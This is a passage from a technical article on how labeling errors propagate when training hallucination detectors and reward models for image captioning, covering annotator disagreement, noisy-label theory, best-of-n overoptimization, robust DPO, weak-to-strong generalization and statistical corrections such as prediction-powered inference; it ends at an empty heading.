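For LLaVA-1.5, changing the training data by only 20 examples cut false alarms by more than half, and about 100 examples lowered the false alarm rate to 4–6% for all five detectors. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples, relative to their number of hallucinations, to reach 5–10%. For these models, the share of real hallucinations that Lookback Lens detected was also 8 to 13 percentage points lower at the largest number of examples.

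Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of mention is. In 1,000 object mentions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ordinary captions, about 50 would be non-assertive, 63 hallucinated and 887 correct. Without the added examples, Lookback Lens would flag about 34 of the non-assertive mentions, 40 of the hallucinated ones and 89 of the correct ones. With the most added examples, it would flag about 4, 32 and 89, respectively. About a quarter of its flags would be right in either case, because correctly named objects cause most of the false alarms at this threshold. The added examples would still reduce false alarms on hedges and negations, which a model trained on the detector's labels might otherwise learn to avoid.

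The type of example mattered as well as the number. When the researchers left hedges out of the added examples but kept the total the same, the detectors flagged 44% to 58% of the newer models' hedges, compared with 18% to 24% when hedges were included. Leaving out depictive mentions had a similar effect, but leaving out negations or purposes raised the rates at which those were flagged by only 2 to 9 percentage points. An anchor therefore needs its own examples of hedges and depictions, because detectors don't learn to accept them from the other types.

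Much of the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and the newer models came from their captions. Adding 10% brought the five detectors down to 2–11% when the newer models were given LLaVA-1.5's captions, but only to 18–46% when they were given their own. A developer who tested the fix on an older model's captions would therefore greatly underestimate how many new labels a current model needs.

Newer models also seem to word hedges differently when the object is absent. In these models, a detector that uses the model's middle layer flagged 73% to 83% of hedges about absent objects and 43% to 47% of hedges about present ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the rates were almost equal, at 64% and 62%. The detector has picked up a real sign that the object is absent, but it doesn't distinguish a hedge such as "possibly a spoon" from a claim that there is a spoon.

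The problem remains even if one treats hedges as weak claims that should be flagged, as some people would. After Hsu and colleagues relabeled every hedge as a claim and retrained the detectors, the detectors still flagged 29% to 58% of the other non-assertive mentions in the newer models' captions, or 12% to 33% after training with the natural share.

The original training data left out non-assertive mentions, but an anchor labeled only by object presence would include many of them as hallucinations. Detectors trained on such an anchor would probably raise even more false alarms, though this remains untested.

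### What annotator disagreement hides

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* treats hedges differently in its dataset. It instructed annotators to leave words like "possibly" unmarked but still judge the hedged claim. If there is no spoon, they should mark "spoon" in "possibly a spoon", which Hsu and colleagues would label non-assertive.

People also disagree when they follow the same instructions. Three annotators judged each of the dataset's 20,000 responses. The paper uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha to measure their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination, regardless of its type or location. For a yes/no judgment, this version equals 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the chance that two annotators agree. Coin tosses would give an alpha of 0, and complete agreement would give 1. The last column is calculated from alpha, as explained below.

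| Responses | Alpha | Two annotators agree | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model responses | 0.41 | 70.5% | 71–82% |
| Responses preselected by a model | 0.46 | 73% | 73–84% |
| Written by people to contain an error | 0.57 | 78.5% | 79–88% |

The same annotators judged all three groups, so the differences come from the responses. The writers had instructions to make each mistake discoverable from the image, which probably made their errors easier to agree on than a model's natural ones. Agreement also varied by model, with an alpha of 0.50 for responses by Gemma 3 (27B) and 0.30 for those by Qwen3-VL (8B).

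#### The highest accuracy a detector can show

Gunjal and colleagues expected disagreement to limit their reward model's accuracy, and alpha gives a range for such a limit. Suppose a share *p* of all possible annotators would say that a response contains a hallucination. A detector does best by giving the majority's answer, which matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The average of this over all responses is the highest accuracy it can expect against one annotator's labels. If annotators judge independently, alpha is the average of (2*p* − 1)², which gives these limits:

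$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2} \;\le\; \text{highest accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{\alpha}}{2}$$

With an alpha of 0.41, the lower limit is 70.5% and the upper limit is 82%. The lower limit applies if annotators agree completely on 41% of responses and split evenly on the rest, and the upper limit applies if they split 82 to 18 on every response. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the reference would raise the upper limit to about 91%. The lower limit would stay at 70.5%, because when annotators are evenly split, a majority of three is equally likely to choose either label.

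*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error rate from the probability of each label, and adds a correction for noisy probabilities. Three votes give a very noisy estimate of these probabilities. At the agreement rate for random responses, all three annotators would agree about 56% of the time. Treating their vote shares as exact probabilities would put the highest possible accuracy at 85%, above the upper limit of 82%, because three matching votes don't show that every other annotator would agree.

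Disagreement among annotators also makes good and mediocre detectors look more alike. Suppose annotators split 82 to 18 on every response, and two detectors give the majority's answer 95% and 85% of the time. They would score 78.8% and 72.4% against one annotator's labels, so the 10-point difference would shrink to about 6.

Object detection models may already have reached the highest score that inconsistent labels allow. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, estimate that contradictory labels in the LVIS dataset cap the standard accuracy score at 62.6 to 67.5 out of 100. The best models already scored at the upper end of that range. A model can also reach the limit by learning the annotators' mistakes, so a score there doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that models are now capable enough for current object-detection problems.

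#### Disagreement about individual words

Annotators disagree far more about which words to mark. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that, in the dataset from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators marked accurate details attached to a wrong one, and some marked a correctly inferred location because the image did not name it.

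The overlap score that Vázquez and colleagues used in the 2026 competition counts a character as hallucinated if any annotator marked it. A detector that marked exactly the characters chosen by at least two annotators would find at most 20% of the reference characters. The score rewards flagging text that most annotators accepted. The Vroom-Vroom team flagged a character when at least two of its five models did, and its average overlap was 0.49. Requiring three models lowered this to 0.46.

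A detector can match reference labels better than people do. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) compared the researchers' own hand labels of hallucinations in text answers with the official labels. The researchers' overlap with the official labels averaged 0.43, with a best individual score of 0.48, while their best AI system reached 0.57. They suspect that they lacked the original reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. A system tuned to the official labels can learn the conventions behind them without finding more real errors.

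Disagreement among models can help locate doubtful human labels. In the Vroom-Vroom team's data, an average of 0.11 annotators marked each character that no model flagged, compared with 0.74 for characters that two models flagged and 2.07 for characters that all five flagged. A developer could ask additional annotators to check the items on which models disagree. But this would miss an error like the scooter labeled as a motorcycle if all the models made the same mistake as the annotator.

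## Calculating how anchor errors reach the larger set

A labeler trained on an anchor with errors like these may produce many more wrong labels, or hardly any. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI-written sentences, 20% of them hallucinated, and an AI labeler with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
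| Accurate | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 24,000 | 76,000 | 100,000 |

The labeler labels 88% of the sentences correctly, but a third of its flags are wrong. Accurate sentences outnumber hallucinated ones four to one, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces 8,000 wrong flags. If the developer deletes every flagged sentence, the hallucination rate falls from 20% to 5.3%, but this also removes 8,000 accurate sentences.

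The flags become less reliable as captioning models improve. At the 6.5% error rate that Saito and colleagues found for GPT-5's sentences, the same labeler would flag 5,200 hallucinated sentences and 9,350 accurate ones, so 64% of its flags would be wrong. Its sensitivity would probably fall too, because the remaining errors are harder to find.

These totals also don't show which hallucinations the labeler misses. In VisionHall, wrong numbers and relations made up 19.6% of the real errors. A labeler that missed all of these but caught every other error would still have a sensitivity of 0.80. If each wrong sentence has one error, filtering would raise the share of sentences with a wrong number or relation from 3.9% to 5.2%, because it would remove only other sentences.

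### What a detector learns from wrong labels

Let *p* be the true probability that a sentence is hallucinated, given everything the detector can observe about the image and the text. Let *a* be the share of hallucinated sentences that annotators miss, and *b* the share of accurate sentences that they wrongly mark. Annotators mark a sentence either because it is hallucinated and they catch it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*p*, or because it is accurate and they mark it anyway, which has probability *b*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives the probability *q* of a mark:

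$$q = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the detector's output equals the frequency of the label. A detector that fits the labels perfectly therefore outputs *q* rather than *p*. The formula assumes that annotators' error rates depend only on the sentence's class. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) studies this kind of error for rates below one half.

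The next table shows what happens if the detector flags a sentence whenever its output exceeds 0.5.

| Missed (*a*) | Wrongly marked (*b*) | Output when *p* = 0.9 | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | *p* above 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | *p* above 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.63 | *p* above 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.64 | *p* above 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | *p* above 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | none |

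When both error rates equal *e*, the formula becomes *q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. If *e* is below 0.5, *q* is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is, so the detector makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Its probabilities are still wrong because equal errors mix the true probability with a uniform guess, as *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains. If *e* is 0.2, the output never falls below 0.2, so a developer who wants to keep only sentences with less than a 10% chance of being hallucinated would keep nothing.

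Equal errors also make labels less informative. Suppose one kind of sentence is hallucinated 60% of the time and another 50%. With perfect labels, annotators mark the first kind as hallucinated 10 percentage points more often, but with an *e* of 0.2 the difference shrinks to 6 points. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many as with perfect labels, or 2.8 times at 20% error and 25 times at 40%.

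One-sided errors do change the detector's decisions. Suppose annotators miss 30% of hallucinations and never mark an accurate sentence as hallucinated. A sentence with probability *p* of being hallucinated is then labeled as hallucinated with probability *q* = 0.7*p*. The detector flags a sentence only when *q* exceeds 0.5, which requires *p* above 0.71, so it leaves sentences with *p* between 0.5 and 0.71 unflagged even though they are more likely wrong than right. If annotators miss half of all hallucinations, *q* never exceeds 0.5 and the detector flags nothing.

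The developer can repair this kind of damage, because *q* still rises with *p* as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which uses particle data, notes that a model can learn the right ranking from such labels and that the only difficulty is finding the threshold. If 30% of hallucinations are missed, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 restores the original decisions. The developer can also recover the true probability as *p* = (*q* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is the two-label case of a matrix calculation in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

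Both repairs require the developer to know *a* and *b*. Liu and Tao show how to estimate such rates from the noisy labels alone. For a sentence that is certainly accurate, *p* is 0 and *q* equals *b*, so the detector's lowest output estimates *b*. Similarly, its highest output estimates 1 − *a*. But the estimate of *a* is too low if annotators catch every obvious error and miss half of the subtle ones. The highest output would then be close to 1, and the developer would conclude that annotators miss almost nothing. The developer can avoid this problem by carefully relabeling a random sample.

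### Errors that more data cannot remove

We can infer little about the finished dataset from the average miss rate unless we also know how the misses are distributed. Suppose a detector could, with perfect labels, recognize all 20,000 hallucinated sentences, so that *p* is always 0 or 1, and that annotators miss 30% of hallucinations but never mark a correct sentence as hallucinated.

If annotators miss 30% of hallucinations at random, *q* is 0.7 for every hallucinated sentence, and the detector flags all 20,000, more than the annotators themselves would catch. But if the 30% consists of types that annotators never mark, such as cups on the wrong side of a kettle, then *a* is 1 and *q* is 0 for those types. The detector misses 6,000 sentences, or 60,000 if the developer labels a million. Changing the threshold would not help, because these sentences get the same score as accurate ones. Training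 on ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only make the detector classify these sentences as accurate with more confidence.

The same applies in reverse to accurate text that annotators always mark, which could include mentions of objects that a caption doesn't describe as present.

Many types of error will fall between these extremes, where a small difference in how carefully annotators work can have a large effect. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 can learn to flag all clearly wrong counts if annotators catch 60% of them, but it learns to flag none if they catch 40%. The change is less abrupt in real detectors because they don't fit the labels perfectly and can't recognize every error. Still, a developer should check the miss rate for each type of error, since an average of 30% could include some types above 50%.

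### Choosing outputs with an imperfect score

Rejection sampling makes overlooked errors more common among the outputs it keeps. Suppose that, of the captions a model writes for a photograph, 20% are free of errors, 60% contain an error that the scorer detects, and 20% contain only an error that it overlooks. If the model writes 16 captions, at least one will almost certainly look clean to the scorer, but half of the captions that look clean contain an overlooked error. Keeping a clean-looking caption instead of a random one therefore lowers the chance of any error from 80% to 50% but raises the chance of an overlooked error from 20% to 50%. Writing 64 captions instead of 16 would leave both chances at 50%.

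When scores are graded, we can calculate how much of a high score is real. Let the score be *S* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the caption's true quality and *E* is the scorer's error, which averages zero. Suppose *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_T² and σ_E². For normal variables, the average of *T* at a given score lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *T* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Because *T* and *E* are independent, the covariance is simply σ_T², so

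$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \mu + k\,(s-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where μ is the average quality. The shrinkage factor *k* is the share of a caption's apparent advantage that is real.

If both variances are 1, *k* is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the scores is √2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen caption's score is 2.50 above average. Its true quality is only 1.25 above average, so the scorer overrates it by 1.25. With a perfect scorer, the chosen caption's true quality would be 1.77 above average.

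Adding more candidates brings diminishing returns. The average maximum of *n* draws never exceeds √(2 log *n*), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze best-of-*n*. In the example, increasing the number of captions from 16 to 64 raises the true gain only from 1.25 to 1.66.

In this model, true quality always rises with the score. Experiments found something worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its choices between text responses. As they selected harder by the smaller models' scores, true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, they fitted the curve

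$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the gain in true quality and α and β_R depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β_R), and beyond that point more candidates make the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage factor and conclude that independent normal errors can't be the whole explanation.

Scorers with systematic errors could produce such a decline. If a scorer overrates remarks about atmosphere, as M-HalDetect's binary model did, a larger *n* makes it more likely that the top-scoring caption will consist mostly of such remarks.

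#### Accuracy is a weak guide to selection

Under the normal model, a scorer with a *k* of 0.5 ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and one with a *k* of 0.79 ranks 85%. Real scorers don't follow this relationship closely. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models with different shares of their training pairs reversed, then used each in turn as the ground truth for judging the others. Accuracy on pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-*n* choices, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

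Accuracy predicted the results better when the test had five responses per prompt instead of two. A developer might therefore learn more by having people rank five captions of each photograph than by collecting the same number of captions in separate pairs.

More preference data helps reward models select better responses, but the improvement is slow. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained text reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 responses and recorded its largest true gain at any number of responses. The gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by 12%.

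The trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. This supports the earlier calculation that a labeler can learn from very noisy data if the noise is random. The researchers did not test errors that recur on the same kind of content.

#### Why shared errors are worse

Averaging several scorers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each of *m* scorers has error variance σ_E² and the correlation between any two scorers' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

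$$\sigma_E^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With both variances at 1, five scorers with independent errors raise *k* from 0.5 to 0.83. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same five scorers raise it only to 0.63, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 0.67.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured the effect of shared errors in text models. They pretrained five language models of each size from different random starting points and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. When one reward model picked the best of *n* responses, models from the same pretraining run rated that choice higher than models from other runs did. Averaging scores from different runs worked better than averaging scores from one run, but neither removed the errors that all the models made. For example, language models trained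 for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

Labelers trained on the same anchor also share whatever errors it teaches them, even if their base models differ.

### Reversed preference pairs in DPO

In the 100,000-sentence example, suppose a second model rewrites all 24,000 flagged sentences to make preference pairs. The 8,000 flagged sentences that were accurate would be labeled as the worse responses in their pairs. If the rewriter replaces a true detail in one of them with a false one, that pair is reversed. This could happen in up to 8,000 pairs, a third of the total.

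Reversed pairs gain influence as training succeeds. Here *d* is the score of the accurate response minus the score of the hallucinated one. A correctly labeled pair pushes *d* up with a strength proportional to σ(−β*d*), and a reversed pair pushes it down with a strength proportional to σ(β*d*). The two are equally strong at the start, when *d* is 0. With a β of 0.1 and a *d* of 5, the strengths are 0.38 and 0.62. At a *d* of 20, they are 0.12 and 0.88, so one reversed pair outweighs seven correctly labeled ones.

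Suppose a share ε of the pairs is reversed at random, and the pairs are similar enough that training changes *d* equally for all of them. The two pushes balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta d) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a third of the pairs reversed, β*d* stops at 0.69, which implies a two-thirds probability that the model prefers the accurate response. Training still favors accuracy, but weakly. If the pairs are less alike, long training can also fit individual reversed pairs and teach the model their specific errors.

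Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random reversals with a modified loss, rDPO. Let *L* be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labeled and *L*′ the loss with the two responses swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a third of the pairs reversed, this is 2*L* − *L*′. That equals twice the correct loss minus the wrong loss for the two thirds of pairs with correct labels, and twice the wrong loss minus the correct loss for the reversed third. In the average over all pairs, the wrong loss cancels, leaving exactly one copy of the correct loss.

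The correction works only on average. A reversed pair still pushes the model in the wrong direction, and harder than in ordinary DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that when a fraction ε of the pairs are reversed, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO does with perfect labels, or nine times as much when a third are reversed.

They tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the pairs reversed at random. rDPO reached a final reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct pairs, while DPO trained on the noisy pairs reached 0.88. Another variant, which only makes training less confident in each label, scored 0.83. But the task was simple, and the researchers knew the share of reversed pairs because they had reversed them.

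Errors from an anchor often depend on content. If a detector always confuses left and right, nearly all pairs about direction could be reversed even though only 5% of pairs in the whole dataset are. An rDPO correction set to 5% would then train the model slightly harder in the wrong direction on those pairs than uncorrected DPO would. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested reversals that depend on a pair's content and found that DPO was among the most sensitive methods and rDPO was moderately resilient. The best method estimated a separate chance of reversal for each pair.

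### Students that outperform their labelers

A model trained on imperfect labels (the student) can still be more accurate than the labeler (the teacher). The standard evidence is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only part of GPT-4's ability. When they added a loss term that let the student keep confident predictions that differed from the teacher's labels, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, the student also correctly answered hard problems where the teacher had failed.

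Later tests gave mixed results. Researchers usually report the share of the gap that the student recovers, where 0% means it matches its teacher and 100% means it matches a student trained on true labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions, 27% on another and −11% on a third, where the student did worse than its teacher. A method that first predicts which questions the student can already answer recovered 65%, 35% and 15% on the same sets.

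#### Vision-language results

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on images by training CLIP on labels from a weaker image classifier, which labeled pictures in 345 categories. The table gives accuracy for three of the six picture styles they tested.

| Model | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
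| Teacher | 67.2% | 31.7% | 67.9% |
| CLIP with an ordinary classifier | 67.0% | 30.6% | 64.9% |
| CLIP with class prototypes | 73.1% | 46.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP trained on true labels | 74.3% | 50.8% | 72.2% |

With an ordinary classifier trained on the teacher's answers, CLIP did no better than its teacher. The prototype method recovered 84% of the gap on clip art. It starts with one vector per category, CLIP's own encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a kettle", and adjusts the vectors to match the teacher's probabilities. Part of the gain came from training on probabilities instead of single answers, since this change alone raised the ordinary classifier to 70.7% on clip art.

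In *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025), several vision-language models searched aerial images for small erosion channels, and a program combined their answers into one set of labels. The combined labels were slightly less accurate than the best single model's, but a student model trained on the combined labels was over 5% more accurate than every labeler.

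Both projects sorted whole images into categories. Neither tested whether a student can find hallucinated words that its teacher misses, which is closer to the problem here.

#### When the student corrects errors and when it copies them

A student copies its teacher's error if it can learn the pattern behind the error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work this out exactly for simple students that combine fixed features linearly. Such a student copies in full the part of the teacher's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. It beats its teacher if the part it filters out is larger than the error it would make even with perfect labels. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

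For hallucination labels, this matches the earlier calculation. If a tired annotator skips a wrong color, nothing in the image or the text predicts the skip, so a student with enough other examples can ignore it. But if the instructions lead every annotator to mark wrong directions as correct, the student will easily learn that rule and copy it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds that training on biased labels does not converge to the truth, however much data the developer adds.

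A student is also more likely to correct its teacher's errors if the two models have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), a theoretical study of labels with systematic bias, finds that teacher-student pairs do better when the two models are less similar. By that standard, ANAH-v2's loop was poorly suited to correcting systematic errors, because it trained every labeler from the same base model.

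Knowledge from pretraining can fill gaps that the labels leave. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simplified model that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and rely on its own pretraining for harder ones. A detector that already understands "left" and "right" might therefore extend what it learned from wrong colors to wrong directions. That is less likely if the anchor contains many wrong directions labeled as accurate. When annotators haven't checked a kind of claim, the developer should leave the words that make it out of training instead of counting them as accurate, as M-HalDetect did with unmarked words.

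*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that in small image networks with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Another option is to filter the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the teacher's internal signals which labels are correct, trains the student on those, and then uses the student as the next teacher. Such a filter may still keep the teacher's confident mistakes.

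Developers can't tell from the AI labels alone whether a student has corrected its teacher's errors or copied them. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, teachers and students, but different true answers. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. No method can reliably tell the two apart without correct labels, even with unlimited unlabeled data, but a small set of correct labels makes it possible. To choose how to combine several teachers, a developer needs a number of correct labels that depends mainly on how many teachers there are, not on how complex the student is.

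## Human spot checks: what they correct and what they leave

Checking a random sample is the usual way to get such a set of correct labels. In the 100,000-sentence example, the AI labeler flags 24% of the sentences, although only 20% are hallucinated. Suppose the developer has people label 400 randomly chosen sentences without seeing the AI labels. If the sample mirrors the full set exactly, they find this:

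| | Flagged by the labeler | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, according to people | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Accurate, according to people | 32 | 288 | 320 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

For now, assume that the checkers make no mistakes.

### Correcting the rate

The older method works backward from sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). If θ is the true hallucination rate, the labeler's flag rate *p* is *Se*·θ + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

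$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.24 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.20$$

This correction can matter a lot when flags are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. With GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%. At the 6% rate, about half of the positive judgments would be false alarms.

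Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the average gap between the AI and human labels instead. The labeler flagged 96 of the 400 sentences and people marked 80, a gap of 4 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the 24% flag rate gives 20% again.

PPI can also compensate for an unlucky sample. Suppose people find hallucinations in 84 of the 400 sampled sentences and the labeler flags 100. The human labels alone would give a rate of 21%. But the labeler flagged 25% of the sample and only 24% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contained too many hallucinations. PPI subtracts the 4-point gap between the labeler's rate and the human rate in the sample from the labeler's 24%, so its estimate is still 20%.

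A tuned version controls how much the AI labels count:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

*ȳ* is the hallucination rate that people found in the sample, and the two *p* terms are the labeler's flag rates outside and inside the sample. Setting λ to 0 removes the labeler from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value in the example is about 0.61.

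*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table shows the results of these formulas for 400 checks, first at the example's 20% hallucination rate and then at the 6.5% rate that human annotators found in GPT-5's sentences. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

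| Method | Standard error at 20% | Standard error at 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| PPI | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.015 | 0.011 |

When the hallucination rate is 20%, tuned PPI makes 400 human labels about as informative as 700 would be without the AI labeler, and the 95% interval narrows from 16–24% to 17–23%. When the rate is 6.5%, ordinary PPI is less precise than ignoring the labeler, because random variation in the number of false alarms adds more noise than the AI labels remove. Tuning solves this by lowering λ, the weight given to the AI labels, to about 0.34.

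Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-and-specificity method unless the labeler is perfect. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For each comparison, they used 41 to 49 human votes (10% of the total) and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The average 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity. The human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so these judges were too weak to help.

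#### When sensitivity and specificity mislead

The older method's one advantage is that a developer can reuse the measured error rates on another dataset. If the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 were known exactly, the standard error in the example would be only 0.002. But as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, reuse assumes that the labeler's error rates stay the same. Suppose specificity drops to 0.88 on a new model's captions. The labeler then flags 25.6% of them, and correcting with the old values gives an estimate of 22.3% instead of the true 20%. HalDec-Bench's detectors did much worse on captions from stronger models, so a developer should recheck the labeler whenever the captioning model changes.

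The formula also becomes unstable when the labeler is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and any error in the flag rate grows fivefold. Having too few human-labeled examples of one class causes similar instability. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. One of its datasets had only three human labels for titles outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

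A reasonable-looking correction can be too uncertain to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between a language model's results in two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% interval of −14.6 to 19.7 points. The calculation allowed for misses even where the sample contained none, instead of treating sensitivity as exactly 100%.

### The individual labels stay wrong

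All of these methods correct the estimated rate but don't change the AI labels. The 400 checks expose 48 wrong labels, which the developer can fix. The full set had 12,000 wrong labels, so 11,952 remain, and the developer doesn't know which ones they are. Correcting the rate doesn't prevent a model trained on the set from learning from these errors.

A nearly correct rate can also hide many errors, because misses and false alarms partly cancel. The AI judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, which together shifted the rate by only 4 points.

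The corrected rate is still useful for deciding whether a dataset is good enough or whether one captioning model hallucinates more than another. For example, correcting the rejection rates in the HSA-DPO recheck this way would have given an estimate of how many pairs were really faulty.

### Design-based supervised learning

Developers often want to know which conditions are associated with hallucinations, such as whether a model makes more errors on photographs taken at night. Suppose 20% of the model's sentences are hallucinated for both day and night photographs, and the labeler catches 80% of them in each group. If it also wrongly flags 10% of accurate sentences about day photographs and 20% of those about night photographs, it will flag 24% of all day sentences and 32% of all night sentences, an 8-point difference that doesn't exist. Subtracting the labeler's average overcount from both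 groups would leave that difference unchanged.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) handles such questions by replacing each AI label with a corrected value before the analysis:

$$\tilde{y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(y - g)$$

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, based on the AI label and facts such as the time of day. *R* is 1 if people checked the item and 0 if they didn't, π is the probability that the item was chosen for checking, and *y* is the human label. *R*/π averages 1, so over many items the predictions cancel out and leave the average human label. The method therefore works even if *g* predicts poorly, but its estimates are less precise.

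In the example, π is 0.004. A flagged sentence has a two-thirds chance of being hallucinated, so *g* is 0.67. If people check it and find it accurate, its corrected value is 0.67 − 250 × 0.67, or about −166. An unflagged sentence that people find hallucinated gets a corrected value of about 237. The averages of these values are right, but the value for a single sentence is meaningless and can't serve as a training label.

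Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied DSL to three image analyses, covering which visual features make protest photographs seem violent, images the Black Lives Matter movement shared on Twitter, and American news coverage of migrant caravans. They show that even small labeling errors can bias an analysis and invalidate its confidence intervals. Zhu and Gligorić (2026), summarizing these results in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, report that intervals based on uncorrected labels were unreliable even when the labels were 90% accurate, but that with DSL and a few hundred human labels, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

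#### A test on short videos

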